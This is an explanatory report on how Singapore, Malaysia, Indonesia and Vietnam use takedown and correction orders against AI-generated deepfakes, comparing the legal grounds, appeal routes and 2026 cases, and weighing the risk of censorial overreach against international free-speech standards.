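# Government takedown orders for AI-generated content in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam, and their risks of overreach

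## How a removal order works and how to judge overreach

The governments of Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam can issue takedown orders, which require a platform, website or internet access provider to remove online content or make it unavailable. Most of these powers predate current AI tools, but officials now use them on AI-generated content, meaning text, images, audio or video that an AI system has made or substantially altered. Their main target is deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, recordings or videos that realistically show a real person doing or saying something they did not. In Malaysia, platforms took down 13,883 deepfake or manipulated-image items after complaints the public made between January 2024 and October 2026, according to The Star's *13,883 deepfake content items removed, 61 cases of AI misuse being probed* (2026).

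The main argument for these powers is that harmful fakes need to be removed quickly. Shin (2026), in *AI in the Age of Fake (Imagined) Content*, cites a meta-analysis in which people did little better than chance at spotting deepfake videos, and warns that reputational, economic or democratic harm can follow within hours. The argument against them is that the same kind of order can remove a forgery, a joke or an embarrassing but genuine recording, and that the office issuing it often has a stake in the result. Overreach means using a removal power beyond what the stated harm requires.

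### From the AI model to the viewer

An invented example shows where a government can step in. A man uses an AI video model to make a clip of the finance minister announcing that the country's largest bank will close permanently at noon the next day. He posts it on a video platform at eight in the evening. By ten, depositors are moving their savings out of the bank by phone.

The model provider, the company that develops the AI model or offers it to users, could have refused the prompt or marked the clip as synthetic. The older takedown laws barely apply to it, because they cover those who publish or carry content. The man is both the deployer, since he used the AI system to make the clip, and the poster. Singapore's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (POFMA), on Singapore Statutes Online, allows orders to posters inside or outside the country. But someone must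 first identify him, which can take longer than the panic lasts. Most orders therefore go to the platform, which can act on the clip without knowing who made it.

The access provider, the telecoms company that connects homes and phones to the internet, can block a whole site but rarely a single video, because encryption usually hides which page a subscriber opens. The takedown rules don't apply to people who only watch, but a viewer who shares the clip becomes a poster. In Singapore, that person can receive an order even if they had no reason to believe the clip was false. POFMA also covers internet messaging services, while Malaysia's *Online Safety Act 2025* (2025), in the Laws of Malaysia series, excludes private messaging.

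### What a government can order

The lightest measures leave the clip up. A Singapore correction direction requires the poster to attach a notice that the statement is false. A version for platforms requires them to show the notice to everyone in Singapore who opens the clip from then on. The government can also make platforms it has designated by regulation send the notice to users who have already watched the clip. This last step may matter most in a bank panic, because those users would not learn from the clip's deletion that it was false.

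A label identifies the clip as AI-generated but, unlike a correction, doesn't address whether its content is true. Shin reports that the European Union, China and South Korea have labelling rules. A label alone might not stop the run on the bank, since some viewers could mistake the clip for a re-enactment of a real announcement.

Geoblocking makes content unavailable in one country while it stays up elsewhere, whereas removal takes it off the service entirely. Singapore's disabling direction is a form of geoblocking, because the platform has to hide the content only from users in Singapore. The Malaysian Act leans towards removal. It has the regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), instruct a platform to make content "permanently inaccessible on its service to all users", without limiting this to users in Malaysia.

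Restricting the man's account affects everything he might post, not just the clip. In Vietnam, the cybersecurity police can require platforms to suspend service to people who post certain prohibited content, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *Law on Cybersecurity Comes into Operation on 1 July 2026*. Singapore's power to restrict accounts is narrower and is meant for fake accounts and coordinated manipulation.

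Blocking a whole service affects every user, including the many who never saw the disputed clip. Indonesia's main instrument is the *Regulation of the Minister of Communication and Informatics Number 5 of 2020*, issued by the ministry that became Komdigi in 2024. If a platform misses the deadline on a complaint from the public, the minister may block it after considering the platform's reasons. If it misses the deadline on a demand from a ministry, the police or a court, the minister must block it. The regulation uses "access blocking" to mean cutting off access, closing accounts or deleting content, so it is hard to tell from the term how severe a measure is.

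In Singapore, the man who posted the clip could be prosecuted personally and face up to five years in prison, or ten if he used a bot or fake account to speed its spread. Unlike a correction direction, a conviction requires proof that he knew, or had reason to believe, that the statement was false and likely to do one of the harms that the Act names.

Besides these measures, governments can request removal, and platforms comply voluntarily, at least formally. The Malaysian total of 13,883 items comes from requests. MCMC bases them on complaints, breaches of the platforms' own community guidelines and local law, according to Astro Awani's *713 kandungan deepfake libat pemimpin politik diturunkan*, a report on deepfakes of political leaders. If a platform deletes the clip under its own guidelines, the man may have no government order to challenge.

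### Three legal grounds, and the problem of satire

In Singapore, a minister can act if someone has communicated a false statement of fact there and the minister considers action to be in the public interest. A statement counts as false if it is misleading, even if only in part or because of the context in which it appears. The public interest covers security, public health, public finances and elections, as well as friendly relations with other countries and public confidence in the government.

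Malaysia's Online Safety Act works from a list of harms:

- child sexual abuse material
- financial fraud
- obscene content
- indecent content
- threatening, abusive or insulting content that may cause harassment, distress, fear or alarm
- content that may incite violence or terrorism
- content that may lead a child to self-harm
- content that may stir up ill-will or disturb public tranquillity
- content that promotes the use or sale of dangerous drugs

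The Act covers any statement that fits a listed category, even a true one. Falsity is not a category, so the Act does not cover a lie that fits none of them.

The third ground is threats to public order or the state. Indonesia prohibits content that breaks any law or causes "community anxiety", and also information on how to reach such content. Vietnam's 2025 cybersecurity law bans online propaganda against the state and information that infringes national security or social order, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins.

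The bank clip fits all of these grounds. The minister never made the announcement, so the clip is false. It may disturb public tranquillity, and it becomes financial fraud if the man adds a link to a "safe" account. It also causes anxiety. The grounds seldom depend on how he made the clip, because one spliced by hand would be just as false and alarming. Vietnam is the exception, since its new law expressly prohibits using AI and deepfakes to fabricate images, voices or false information for illegal purposes, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam strengthens protection of human, civil rights in cyberspace*.

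Satire is harder to judge. Suppose the man's clip shows the minister announcing that the bank will close because nobody can find the key. POFMA defines a statement of fact as one that a reasonable person would take as a representation of fact, so the Act doesn't cover an obvious joke. But a deepfake is designed to look real, and the signals that it is a joke are easily lost. If a stranger cuts off the last ten seconds and reposts the clip without its caption, the same footage can become a false statement.

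The other two grounds do not depend on whether viewers would believe the clip. A parody that everyone recognises as parody can still insult, offend or stir up ill-will. The Malaysian schedule exempts material that raises awareness of fraud or drug abuse, and images of private parts for education, science or medicine, but it has no exemption for parody, satire or news reporting.

### The four systems side by side

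Vietnam's National Assembly passed a Law on Cybersecurity in 2018. On 10 December 2025 it passed a replacement with the same name, which has been in force since 1 July 2026. Singapore's Parliament passed POFMA on 8 May 2019, and it took effect that October. Indonesia's regulation followed on 24 November 2020.

In April 2018, weeks before a general election, Malaysia's Parliament passed an Anti-Fake News Act that made spreading false news a crime. The government lost the election, and Parliament voted to repeal the Act in 2019. The Online Safety Act, in force since 1 January 2026, instead relies on its list of harms and places duties on companies. It places none on individual users, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Short Deadlines, Significant Penalties* (2026), though other Malaysian laws still apply to them.

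| | Singapore (POFMA, 2019) | Malaysia (Online Safety Act 2025) | Indonesia (Regulation 5 of 2020) | Vietnam (Law on Cybersecurity, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | False statement of fact, plus public interest | Nine listed harms | Breach of any law, public anxiety or disorder, help in reaching prohibited content | Threats to national security, public order or social safety |
| Decision-maker | Any minister, through the POFMA Office | MCMC; platforms decide on user reports | The minister, acting on demands from the public, ministries, police or courts | Cybersecurity forces of the Ministry of Public Security |
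| Deadline | Set in each direction | Set in each MCMC instruction; for user reports, from immediate hiding to 12 hours, depending on content and stage | 24 hours; 4 hours if urgent | 24 hours; 6 hours if national security is at risk |
| Maximum penalty | For a platform, S$1 million plus S$100,000 a day after conviction; for a person, S$20,000 and 12 months in prison | RM1 million plus RM100,000 a day after conviction for ignoring an instruction; RM10 million for breach of general duties | Fines under state revenue rules, then blocking of the service | Set in other laws, including the Penal Code |
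| Appeal | To the minister, then to the High Court on three grounds | To a tribunal under a High Court judge, then judicial review | Request to the same minister to unblock | None in the procedure that Rajah & Tann Asia describe |

Deadlines in Indonesia and Vietnam run from the authorities' demand, while Malaysia's fixed periods run from steps in the platform's own handling of a user's report. A platform that leaves the bank clip up despite an order risks a fine, while POFMA protects from civil and criminal liability those who act with care and in good faith to comply. A cautious company will therefore tend towards over-removal, which means removing lawful content because of an order, a deadline or fear of a penalty.

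### Four tests of overreach

The usual standard for judging such powers is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a treaty with 175 parties. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. A state may restrict that freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals. The list does not include preventing falsehoods, so a ban on false statements must serve one of the listed aims. Two of Singapore's public-interest grounds, friendly relations with other countries and confidence in the government, do not clearly fit any of them.

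The first test is whether the law is clear enough for people to tell in advance what it forbids, which corresponds to the demand that restrictions rest on law. The man with the bank clip could have expected it to be forbidden in any of the four countries. A depositor who posts a genuine recording of a banker admitting to losses would find the outcome harder to predict. In Indonesia that recording might cause "community anxiety", and the regulation lets ministries and agencies decide what counts as such. Human Rights Watch, in *Indonesia* (2021), called the definition of prohibited content extremely broad. The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, in *Legal Analysis Indonesia Ministerial Regulation 5* (2021), urged the government to revoke the regulation immediately.

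A decision is independent if the person who makes it has no stake in it. Article 19 does not require a court to approve every order, but an official embarrassed by a clip is badly placed to judge whether removing it is necessary. In Singapore, the finance minister could issue the instruction about the fake of himself, and the POFMA Office would have to carry it out. In Vietnam, the police ministry decides. Malaysia uses a regulator, which puts more distance between politicians and the decision, at least on paper.

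An effective appeal lets the person whose content was removed promptly challenge the point in dispute before someone other than the original decision-maker. The Covenant separately obliges states to provide an effective remedy when they violate a right. Singapore's High Court can set aside a direction to a poster only if the poster did not communicate the statement, if the statement is true or is not one of fact, or if compliance is technically impossible. The court cannot set a direction aside because it did not serve the public interest, and the direction normally stays in force during the appeal. In roughly the Act's first five years, the courts dismissed six challenges in full and allowed one in part, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed*.

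Malaysia's tribunal is open to any "person who is aggrieved" by an MCMC instruction, which could include the person who posted the content. The tribunal cannot review a mere request to a platform, and the 13,883 removals resulted from such requests. In Indonesia, a blocked service that asks the minister for restoration has to prove that the prohibited content is gone. This procedure does not settle whether the original order was lawful.

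The last test is whether the measure is proportionate. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, takes "necessary" to mean that a state should choose the least intrusive measure that would work. For the bank clip, a correction sent to everyone who saw it and a geoblock on the clip would probably be enough. Suspending the man's account makes sense if he keeps uploading copies. Blocking the platform would cut off a channel through which the bank and the real minister could deny the story. Singapore does best on this test. The POFMA Office's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act* describes corrections as the primary tool, with disabling directions reserved for more serious cases. Malaysia's Act has no such gradation. Once MCMC finds, on a user's report, that content on a platform is harmful, it must order permanent removal.

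Of the four states, the Covenant binds only Vietnam, which acceded in 1982, and Indonesia, which acceded in 2006. Malaysia and Singapore have not joined, so critics can judge them against Article 19, but they have no treaty obligation to follow it. Vietnam and Indonesia also offer the weakest appeals against removal orders. As of July 2021, United Nations records listed none of the four as a party to the Optional Protocol, which allows individuals to bring complaints to the Human Rights Committee.

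## Singapore: correction notices, blocking directions and election rules

Singapore has four laws that can apply to deepfakes. The government has so far mostly used POFMA, the 2019 falsehoods law, to add corrections to posts and leave them up. The Online Criminal Harms Act 2023 lets the police hide content they suspect of furthering a crime. A 2024 amendment to the election laws bans realistic fakes of candidates during a campaign. A 2025 law created the Online Safety Commission, which has taken complaints from victims of online harm since 29 June 2026. The law the government uses determines whether the public can still see the disputed post and who can review the order.

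### From the minister to the access provider

Under POFMA, a minister can act against a false statement of fact if doing so is in the public interest. The public-interest condition is easy to meet because the Act requires only that acting be "necessary or expedient" for one of its aims, whereas Article 19 of the Covenant accepts only what is necessary. A minister can act even after the poster has edited or deleted the statement.

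The POFMA Office then serves the direction on the poster. The direction identifies the statement, specifies what the notice must say and sets a deadline. It can also require the poster to put the notice beside every copy of the statement, or substantially similar statement, that he has posted, and to publish the notice in a newspaper at his own expense.

The minister can also give orders directly to the platform, on the same two conditions, without waiting for the poster to disobey. The platform's notice must be conspicuous and close to the false statement, and a bare link to the facts isn't enough. For a serious falsehood, the minister can make a platform send a notice to all its users in Singapore, and can also make newspapers, broadcasters and telecoms companies carry it. Those companies can sue the author for their costs if the author knew, or had reason to believe, that the statement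 was false and harmful.

Ignoring a direction is a crime, even while an appeal is pending, and an organisation that posted the statement can be fined up to S$500,000. The minister can also have the media and telecoms regulator, the Info-communications Media Development Authority (IMDA), order internet access providers to block the page or site. A provider that refuses can be fined S$20,000 a day, up to S$500,000 in total. Providers can rarely block a single page, so a blocking order may cut off much more than the disputed statement.

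Ministers can also make a website, page or chat group a "declared online location" if at least three falsehoods that were the subject of directions first appeared there in the previous six months, according to the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026). The owner must then tell visitors about the declaration and may not profit from the location. If the owner omits the notice or carries paid content there, the government can order platforms to stop users in Singapore from reaching it.

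A recipient can appeal to the High Court only after asking the minister who started the case to change or cancel the direction and being refused. During the appeal, the court can suspend the direction only if the recipient shows an arguable case that compliance is technically impossible. In the bank example, the finance minister would be the first to review his own order about the fake of himself. The Act provides for an alternate authority to take over during election periods, when ministers are usually candidates.

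### What the Court of Appeal decided in 2021

POFMA doesn't specify who bears the burden of proof in court, and in 2020 two High Court judges reached opposite conclusions. One put it on the minister, in a case brought by the Singapore Democratic Party, an opposition party that had received three correction directions over an article and two Facebook posts about jobs. The other put it on the recipient of the direction, in a case brought by The Online Citizen, a news site, over an article that repeated a Malaysian organisation's claims about "brutal and unlawful" hangings in Changi Prison.

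The Court of Appeal, Singapore's highest court, settled the point in 2021 by placing the burden on the recipient. According to the Singapore Judiciary's *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA*, the recipient must first show a prima facie case of reasonable suspicion that one of the grounds for setting the direction aside applies, for instance that the statement is true. The minister must then show that the ground does not apply, and the court decides which side is more likely to be right. The judges reasoned that courts presume officials act lawfully. They also feared that, without this threshold, anyone who had spread a falsehood could force the minister to defend the direction against a baseless challenge. The regulations require the minister to give reasons for calling a statement false, so the recipient has something specific to answer.

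This is a small burden for someone who has their own documents, but a much heavier one for someone who repeats a claim about events inside a prison or a ministry, because the government holds most of the evidence. The Online Citizen offered no proof that the claims about the hangings were true, and it lost even though it had only reported what others alleged. Similarly, if a minister dismisses a genuine recording as AI-generated, the person who made it can produce the original file, but someone who only shared it usually cannot.

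The court ruled against the government on another point. The Attorney-General had argued that a direction against a falsehood raised no free-speech question because Singapore's constitution doesn't protect false speech. Mothership (2021) reported that Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon called it "untenable" to treat a statement as false because a minister had identified it as false. The constitution continues to protect a statement until a court finds it false.

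The court nonetheless upheld the law, mainly because a correction leaves the recipient free to keep the post up, edit it and tell readers that he disputes the notice. This is a good argument for corrections but a weaker one for stop communication directions, which require the poster to make the statement unavailable in Singapore. The court also reasoned that, even if the law did restrict speech, Parliament had considered it necessary for public order, which in the court's view includes trust in government and in elections.

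The judges also gave ministers some room in how they read a post, since a direction can stand if just one of several reasonable readings is false. The SDP had written of a "rising proportion" of Singaporean professionals, managers, executives and technicians losing their jobs. The court held that an appreciable part of the audience would take this to mean a rising number, which was false. The party won only on a graphic about "local" employment, which the minister had read as covering permanent residents as well as citizens. The court found that readers would not have understood it that way. This was the only partial success in roughly the Act's first five years.

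The ruling makes satire riskier than the text of the Act alone suggests. The Act still doesn't cover an obvious joke, but if a noticeable minority of viewers took the clip of the minister and the lost bank key seriously, a minister could argue that it contains a false announcement, whatever its maker intended. No court appears to have ruled on this argument in a case about an AI-generated parody.

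### What ministers have ordered so far

By 1 July 2026 ministers had used POFMA in 92 cases, or about 14 a year. The POFMA Office counts the following directions and orders, including four that ministers later cancelled or lifted.

| Measure | Who has to act | What happens to the content | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction direction | Poster | Stays up with a notice | 146 |
| Targeted correction direction | Platform | Stays up, and users who open it see a notice | 39 |
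| General correction direction | Platforms, newspapers, broadcasters or telecoms companies | Stays up, and a notice goes out to users or readers at large | 5 |
| Stop communication direction | Poster | Poster makes it unavailable in Singapore | 0 |
| Disabling direction | Platform | Platform hides it from users in Singapore | 0 |
| Account restriction direction | Platform | Platform stops the account from reaching users in Singapore | 0 |
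| Access blocking order | Access provider | Provider blocks the page or site | 5 |
| Access disabling order | Platform | Platform cuts off access to a declared online location | 3 |

All 190 directions required a notice and none required anyone to take a statement down, so in practice POFMA is a correction law. The eight orders in the last two rows did hide content, but mainly as a penalty for refusing to comply with the milder measures. Ministers had also declared 27 online locations, and 16 of those declarations have since expired.

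The figures are limited evidence of restraint. They do not show how many people deleted a post rather than carry a notice calling it false, or how many decided not to post at all. They also do not show how many cases involved AI. The office breaks out only one subject, COVID-19, which accounted for 21 of the 38 cases between 2020 and early 2023. Critics also object to the choice of recipients, who include opposition politicians and independent media.

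### Hiding content under the Online Criminal Harms Act

The government can use the Online Criminal Harms Act to have content taken out of public view. Parliament passed the Act on 5 July 2023 and most of it took effect on 1 February 2024, according to Singapore Statutes Online's *Online Criminal Harms Act 2023* (2023). An office within the police issues the directions. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), says the office needs reasonable suspicion that an online activity furthers one of the criminal offences listed in the Act. For scams and malicious cyber activity, suspicion that someone is preparing such an activity is enough. The office does not have to show that anything is false. The ministry confirmed that both tests cover deepfake images and videos.

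More than nine in ten pieces of content taken down under the Act were scam websites, advertisements, listings or accounts, according to Chua (2026), in *Over 9 in 10 pieces of criminal cybercontent taken down were scams*. The police told her that online services had acted on every direction, generally within 24 hours. This speed is risky when a direction targets speech rather than a scam, because a platform that always complies within a day is unlikely to be examining the police's legal reasoning very closely.

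The police also use the Act to make platforms change how they work. In September 2025 they required Meta to act against scam advertisements and profiles on Facebook that impersonated senior members of the government. Scams impersonating those people became rarer, but scammers began to impersonate others, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026). A second directive in January 2026 added more people and required enhanced facial recognition. It applies whether or not the scammer used AI.

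Some directions concern offensive speech. In March 2026 the police sent Meta five disabling directions over reposts of a video that showed a man stepping on a Quran, apparently on a Singapore bus. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Disabling Directions under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026), the police judged that the video insulted a religion, which is an offence. Under POFMA, a minister could have corrected a false claim about where or when the incident took place, but not the insult.

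Anyone challenging a direction first asks for reconsideration and can then go to a Reviewing Tribunal, which consists of a District Judge or Magistrate. The President appoints the tribunal's members on the Cabinet's advice, and the direction stays in force while it is being challenged, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Introduction to OCHA*. The recipient can therefore get a review from a judge outside the police. But a disabling direction goes to the platform, which has little reason to spend money defending a user's post.

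### Fakes of candidates during elections

The election ban is narrower than the other laws and easier to apply. It covers online election advertising, generated or manipulated by digital means, that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do. The ban runs from the day the President issues the writ of election until polls close, according to MDDI's *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections*. The Returning Officer, who runs the election, can order the people who posted the content, social media services and access providers to take it down or disable access to it. Nobody has to weigh the public interest or find that the fake did harm, so the ban covers flattering deepfakes of candidates as well as damaging ones.

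Parliament passed the ban on deepfakes of candidates on 15 October 2024. It first applied in the 2025 general election, from 15 April, when the President issued the writ, to 3 May, when Singapore voted, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2025). Campaign guidelines extended the protection to people who had paid their election deposit but were not yet formally candidates, according to Chelvan and Chan's *Law banning deepfakes of candidates in place for first time in GE2025* (2025).

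The broadcaster CNA counted 73 AI-generated videos about the election posted since 15 April, according to The Week's *Surge in AI-generated political videos ahead of Singapore general elections* (2025). As many as 11 contained generated or altered images of prospective candidates and so may have broken the law. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong appeared in seven of them. The most widely circulated was a TikTok video of more than two minutes with an AI-generated portrait of Wong and a synthetic voice speaking Thai, according to Connected to India's *Surge in AI videos on Singapore GE2025 raises concerns* (2025).

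A further 16 videos combined genuine footage of prospective candidates with AI avatars or synthetic voice-overs. The ban is harder to apply to these videos because the footage shows something the candidate did do, even when the narrator lies about it. Someone spreading political falsehoods can therefore avoid the ban by leaving the candidate's face and voice unaltered, though POFMA would still apply to what the narrator says.

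The digital ministry said it was "closely monitoring" the online space and would notify the public of any issues. It is unclear whether the Returning Officer ordered anyone to remove any of the 11 videos. The 2025 campaign is therefore evidence of how much AI-generated material an election attracts, but it shows very little about how strictly officials apply the ban.

### The Online Safety Commission

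The Online Safety Commission works from complaints by people who have suffered harm, whereas a POFMA case often begins with a minister objecting to a claim about the government. The commission supports the Commissioner of Online Safety, an office created by the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025. For now, the commission handles five kinds of harm: harassment, doxxing (publishing someone's identifying details in order to harm them), stalking, intimate image abuse and image-based child abuse. Victims of harassment or stalking must first complain to the platform and give it 24 hours. Victims of the other three can go straight to the commission, according to the Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026).

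The commission's coverage of deepfakes is uneven. An annex by the Ministry of Law specifies that intimate images and images of child abuse can be "real or generated", so a woman who finds an AI-made nude of herself online can already go to the commission. A shopkeeper shown abusing his customers in a deepfake probably cannot, unless the clip also amounts to harassment. The category that seems to fit his case best is "inauthentic material abuse", one of eight that the government will phase in later. The others include online impersonation, the publication of false material, incitement of enmity and statements that harm someone's reputation. The government gave no dates for these eight categories in its launch announcement.

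The Commissioner needs only a reason to suspect harm to order the poster, the administrator of a group or the platform to make the material unavailable in Singapore. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, X, TikTok and the local HardwareZone forums have extra duties. Orders to these six services can cover a whole class of material, including future posts, and can require them to disable identical copies, restrict new accounts that a perpetrator opens, and reduce engagement with a class of material. If a platform refuses, access providers may have to block it and app stores may have to stop distributing its app.

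Orders against a class of future material carry the most obvious risk of over-removal. The ministry's example is an order covering all content with particular hashtags or slurs aimed at a victim. A platform that filtered for those terms without checking each post by hand would also remove a news report or a friend's defence of the victim that repeated them.

The review procedure is better than POFMA's. The poster, the victim or the platform can request a free reconsideration within 14 days, and then appeal to a six-member panel for S$200. The panel can revoke, vary or replace the Commissioner's decision, and the Act does not limit it to three grounds, as POFMA does the High Court. Its chair is a law dean and former Senior District Judge, and its members include a psychiatrist and a counselling psychologist. The Minister for Digital Development and Information appointed them for three years,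 which gives the government some influence over the panel, though less than a minister has when reviewing his own direction.

Victims can also go to court without going through the commission. Once a victim sends a notice in the prescribed form, 12 named services, including WhatsApp, Telegram and Reddit, have 48 hours to respond to most harms. They have 24 hours for intimate images and child abuse, or six if the images are explicit. For these two harms, a court must award at least S$5,000 per image to a victim who proves the claim.

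### Two decisions in 2026

The government's choices in the first half of 2026 show how much depends on its discretion. The first case concerned YouTube videos about Prime Minister Wong. CNA analysed nearly 300 of them, from more than 30 channels, and found that seven in ten attacked him, usually with invented stories about a threat to his leadership. They had computer-generated Mandarin voices and traditional Chinese subtitles, and their makers used hashtags about Singapore to push them into search results. The videos drew millions of views, though many may have come from bots, according to the South China Morning Post's *Singapore prime minister attacked by hundreds of Chinese-language fake AI videos*.

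YouTube terminated the channels that CNA had flagged, under its policy against spam, scams and deceptive practices (Malay Mail, 2026). The government issued no direction. Fadli Fawzi, an opposition member of parliament, asked why it had not corrected a video of 17 January that called Wong's resignation "a foregone conclusion". MDDI (2026) replied on 5 March that people living in Singapore would recognise the storylines as made up, that the press had already reported the government's statement, and that YouTube had removed most of the videos. It acknowledged that similar videos and accounts had resurfaced.

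POFMA allowed the ministry to issue a direction. The ministry had called the claims fabricated, and a minister can order a correction after a video has gone, including a notice to people who have already watched it. The ministry's strongest reason for not issuing one was that a correction has little to add when the platform has deleted the video and the press has carried the denial. The argument that viewers would see through the stories is weaker. The videos may well have been too far-fetched for most Singaporeans, but the ministry cited no evidence on who believed them. Anthony Tung, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, has warned that "detection does not equal rejection". He was commenting on another CNA investigation, into hundreds of AI-generated videos that used the likeness of the Chinese businessman Jack Ma to spread falsehoods about Singapore, according to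 NUS Computing's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube*.

The Online Citizen, which has itself received POFMA directions, contrasted the decision with the 89 cases in which ministers had used the Act by then. Its report, *Govt declines to issue POFMA directions over AI-generated videos targeting PM Wong* (2026), describes most of those targeted under the Act as politicians, independent media and activists. The comparison is a fair challenge to the government's consistency, but it doesn't show that a direction was needed here. A correction would have left the videos up with a notice, but the government left the matter to YouTube, which deleted whole channels.

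Three months later, on 6 June, the police directed Google, Meta and X to hide 14 posts about Singapore's Indian community from users in Singapore. The posts alleged that Indians were overrunning the country, that its multiracial policy was a façade, and that ethnic Indian politicians would favour Indian immigrants. One compared the growth of the community to a "concentration of curry". The Ministry of Home Affairs and the police judged that the posts probably broke section 298A of the Penal Code, which makes it an offence to knowingly promote enmity between racial groups.

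AI seems to have played a small part in these posts. The ministry did not mention it in its statement. It described selective use of real footage, such as crowds in Little India, probably filmed on a weekend when migrant workers have their day off, and Hindu or other Indian devotees at a religious festival. The best evidence comes from a Straits Times article on five of the accounts, which The Star also published as *Anti-Indian posts on Singapore* (2026). One Hong Kong-based YouTube channel mixed clips that seemed to come from a Chinese comedian with what looked like AI-generated news broadcasts, and the ministry had flagged one of those videos. Another channel republished videos by a popular storyteller on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. At least one of the 14 posts therefore probably contained AI-generated video, but AI was not the reason for blocking any of them.

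The difference in treatment therefore has little to do with the use of AI. The government issued no order against a campaign made almost wholly with AI, but blocked 14 posts made mostly by people. Part of the reason is legal. "Singapore's culture is fundamentally Chinese" is an opinion, so a minister could not have corrected it as a false statement of fact, and a correction notice would have left the insults visible. The posts were also still available, whereas YouTube had already dealt with most of the Wong videos. Ministers considered the harm more serious, too. Asked whether publicity might spread the posts further, Edwin Tong, the Law Minister and Second Minister for Home Affairs, replied that the concern was "not just about traction" but about social cohesion, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore blocks 14 social media posts targeting Indian community* (2026). He added that various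 foreign users had probably generated the content organically, and that there was no evidence of a campaign by any government.

Hiding 14 individual posts in one country is a narrow measure, and it may not have achieved much. The YouTube channel that copied the storyteller had 199 subscribers, while the original Douyin video, which the directions did not cover, had more than 66,000 likes. A more serious weakness is that the ministry summarised the posts without listing them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the police hid only racial incitement or also criticism of the government. When The Straits Times asked whether the directions covered a group of accounts that used AI-generated videos to criticise the blocking, the ministry was unable to give details.

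In May, a month before the 14 blocks, Sylvia Lim, another opposition member, asked the government whether it tests political deepfakes on vulnerable groups before deciding that they are too obviously fake to need a POFMA direction. She also asked how much public confusion a video must cause before the government acts under the Online Criminal Harms Act. MDDI answered by setting out the conditions in the two laws, and added that it assesses content "holistically" and that no single factor decides a case.

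The reply left her first question unanswered. It mentions no testing, though it acknowledges that some people are less able to tell fact from falsehood online and points to public education, including AI workshops for older people. On her second question, the police need to suspect an offence, so confusion is not the legal test. If a political deepfake misleads many people but furthers no listed crime, any action against it depends entirely on whether a minister thinks a correction worthwhile, and the ministry has published no criteria for that choice. The government could publish its reasons after each decision, as it did in March when a member of parliament asked. Keeping the exact threshold secret might stop manipulators from staying just below it, but publishing reasons afterwards would not give them that help.

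In July, Neo Kok Beng, a nominated member of parliament, asked whether the existing laws were too reactive. Goh Pei Ming, Minister of State for Home Affairs, answered that the authorities had several levers, including "going upstream" (Hamzah, 2026, *More fake, AI content entering S’pore’s online space*). He did not propose a new law but said that the government reviews its laws regularly. Six days later, CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026) reported that about 500 TikTok videos with false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia had drawn more than three million views in total.

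## Malaysia: removal requests, platform licences and the Online Safety Act

The Malaysian authorities get far more content removed than Singapore's do, mostly through requests to platforms. Singapore's ministers had used POFMA in 92 cases by July 2026. In Malaysia, platforms took down 40,214 bullying-related items between 1 January and 15 November 2026 after requests from MCMC, the communications regulator, according to The Star's *Over 40,000 bullying-related posts taken down this year, Dewan Rakyat told* (2026). Platforms may refuse these requests. But since 2025 the government has added a licence, an Online Safety Act and two codes, and a platform that neglects its duties under the Act risks a penalty of up to RM10 million.

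### Section 233 and the removal request

Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 is one of the main Malaysian laws on what people post. It makes it an offence to send an obscene, indecent, false, menacing or grossly offensive message with intent to annoy, abuse, threaten or harass another person. Until an amendment took effect on 11 February 2025, a message had to be only "offensive", not "grossly offensive", according to *The Intent Test*, an analysis by the law firm LHAG.

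A deepfake will usually count as false, but falsity alone is not an offence. The man who faked the finance minister's announcement probably breaks section 233 if he wanted to frighten depositors. If he only wanted advertising revenue, prosecutors would find the intent harder to prove.

Section 233 makes sending the message a crime, but it doesn't require a platform to delete anything. The same Act provides that nothing in it permits censorship of the internet. MCMC therefore relies heavily on requests, and the platform decides whether to remove the post under its own guidelines or Malaysian law. Akmal (2026), in *MCMC alat politik?*, reported that the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, cited the platforms' discretion in September 2026 to deny that MCMC was a political tool, saying that even a complaint from him would not guarantee removal.

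In practice, platforms seem to rarely refuse removal requests, at least in fraud cases. Between 1 January and 15 August 2025, MCMC asked them to remove 439 social media posts that used deepfakes for fraud, according to Bernama, the national news agency. They removed 417, or 95%, according to The Sun. But platforms have little reason to defend a scam, so the figure is poor evidence of how they respond when MCMC objects to a political parody.

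Prosecuting the poster is harder than requesting removal. MCMC has to refer the case to the Attorney General's Chambers, and the Public Prosecutor must consent in writing to a prosecution, according to the Communications Ministry's reply to Parliament, published by Astro Awani. MCMC needs no such outside consent to request removal.

### The challenge to "offensive" and "annoy"

In June 2020 Heidy Quah, a human rights activist, posted on Facebook about cramped conditions and poor health precautions in immigration detention centres during the pandemic. A year later prosecutors charged her under section 233 with sending an "offensive" communication with intent to annoy. Because the charge was defective, the trial court discharged her in April 2022 without acquitting her (Baker McKenzie, 2025). By then she had already asked the High Court to declare the words "offensive" and "annoy" unconstitutional.

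Malaysia's constitution guarantees citizens freedom of speech but lets Parliament restrict it for certain purposes, including public order. On 19 August 2025 the Court of Appeal struck the words "offensive" and "annoy" from section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act. It held that offending or annoying someone could not be treated as a matter of public order, The Vibes reported. The ruling did not reopen past cases. Newswav's *Federal Court grants govt leave to appeal ruling* reports that the Federal Court, Malaysia's highest court, suspended the ruling until it could hear the government's appeal, on the government's undertaking not to continue the affected prosecutions.

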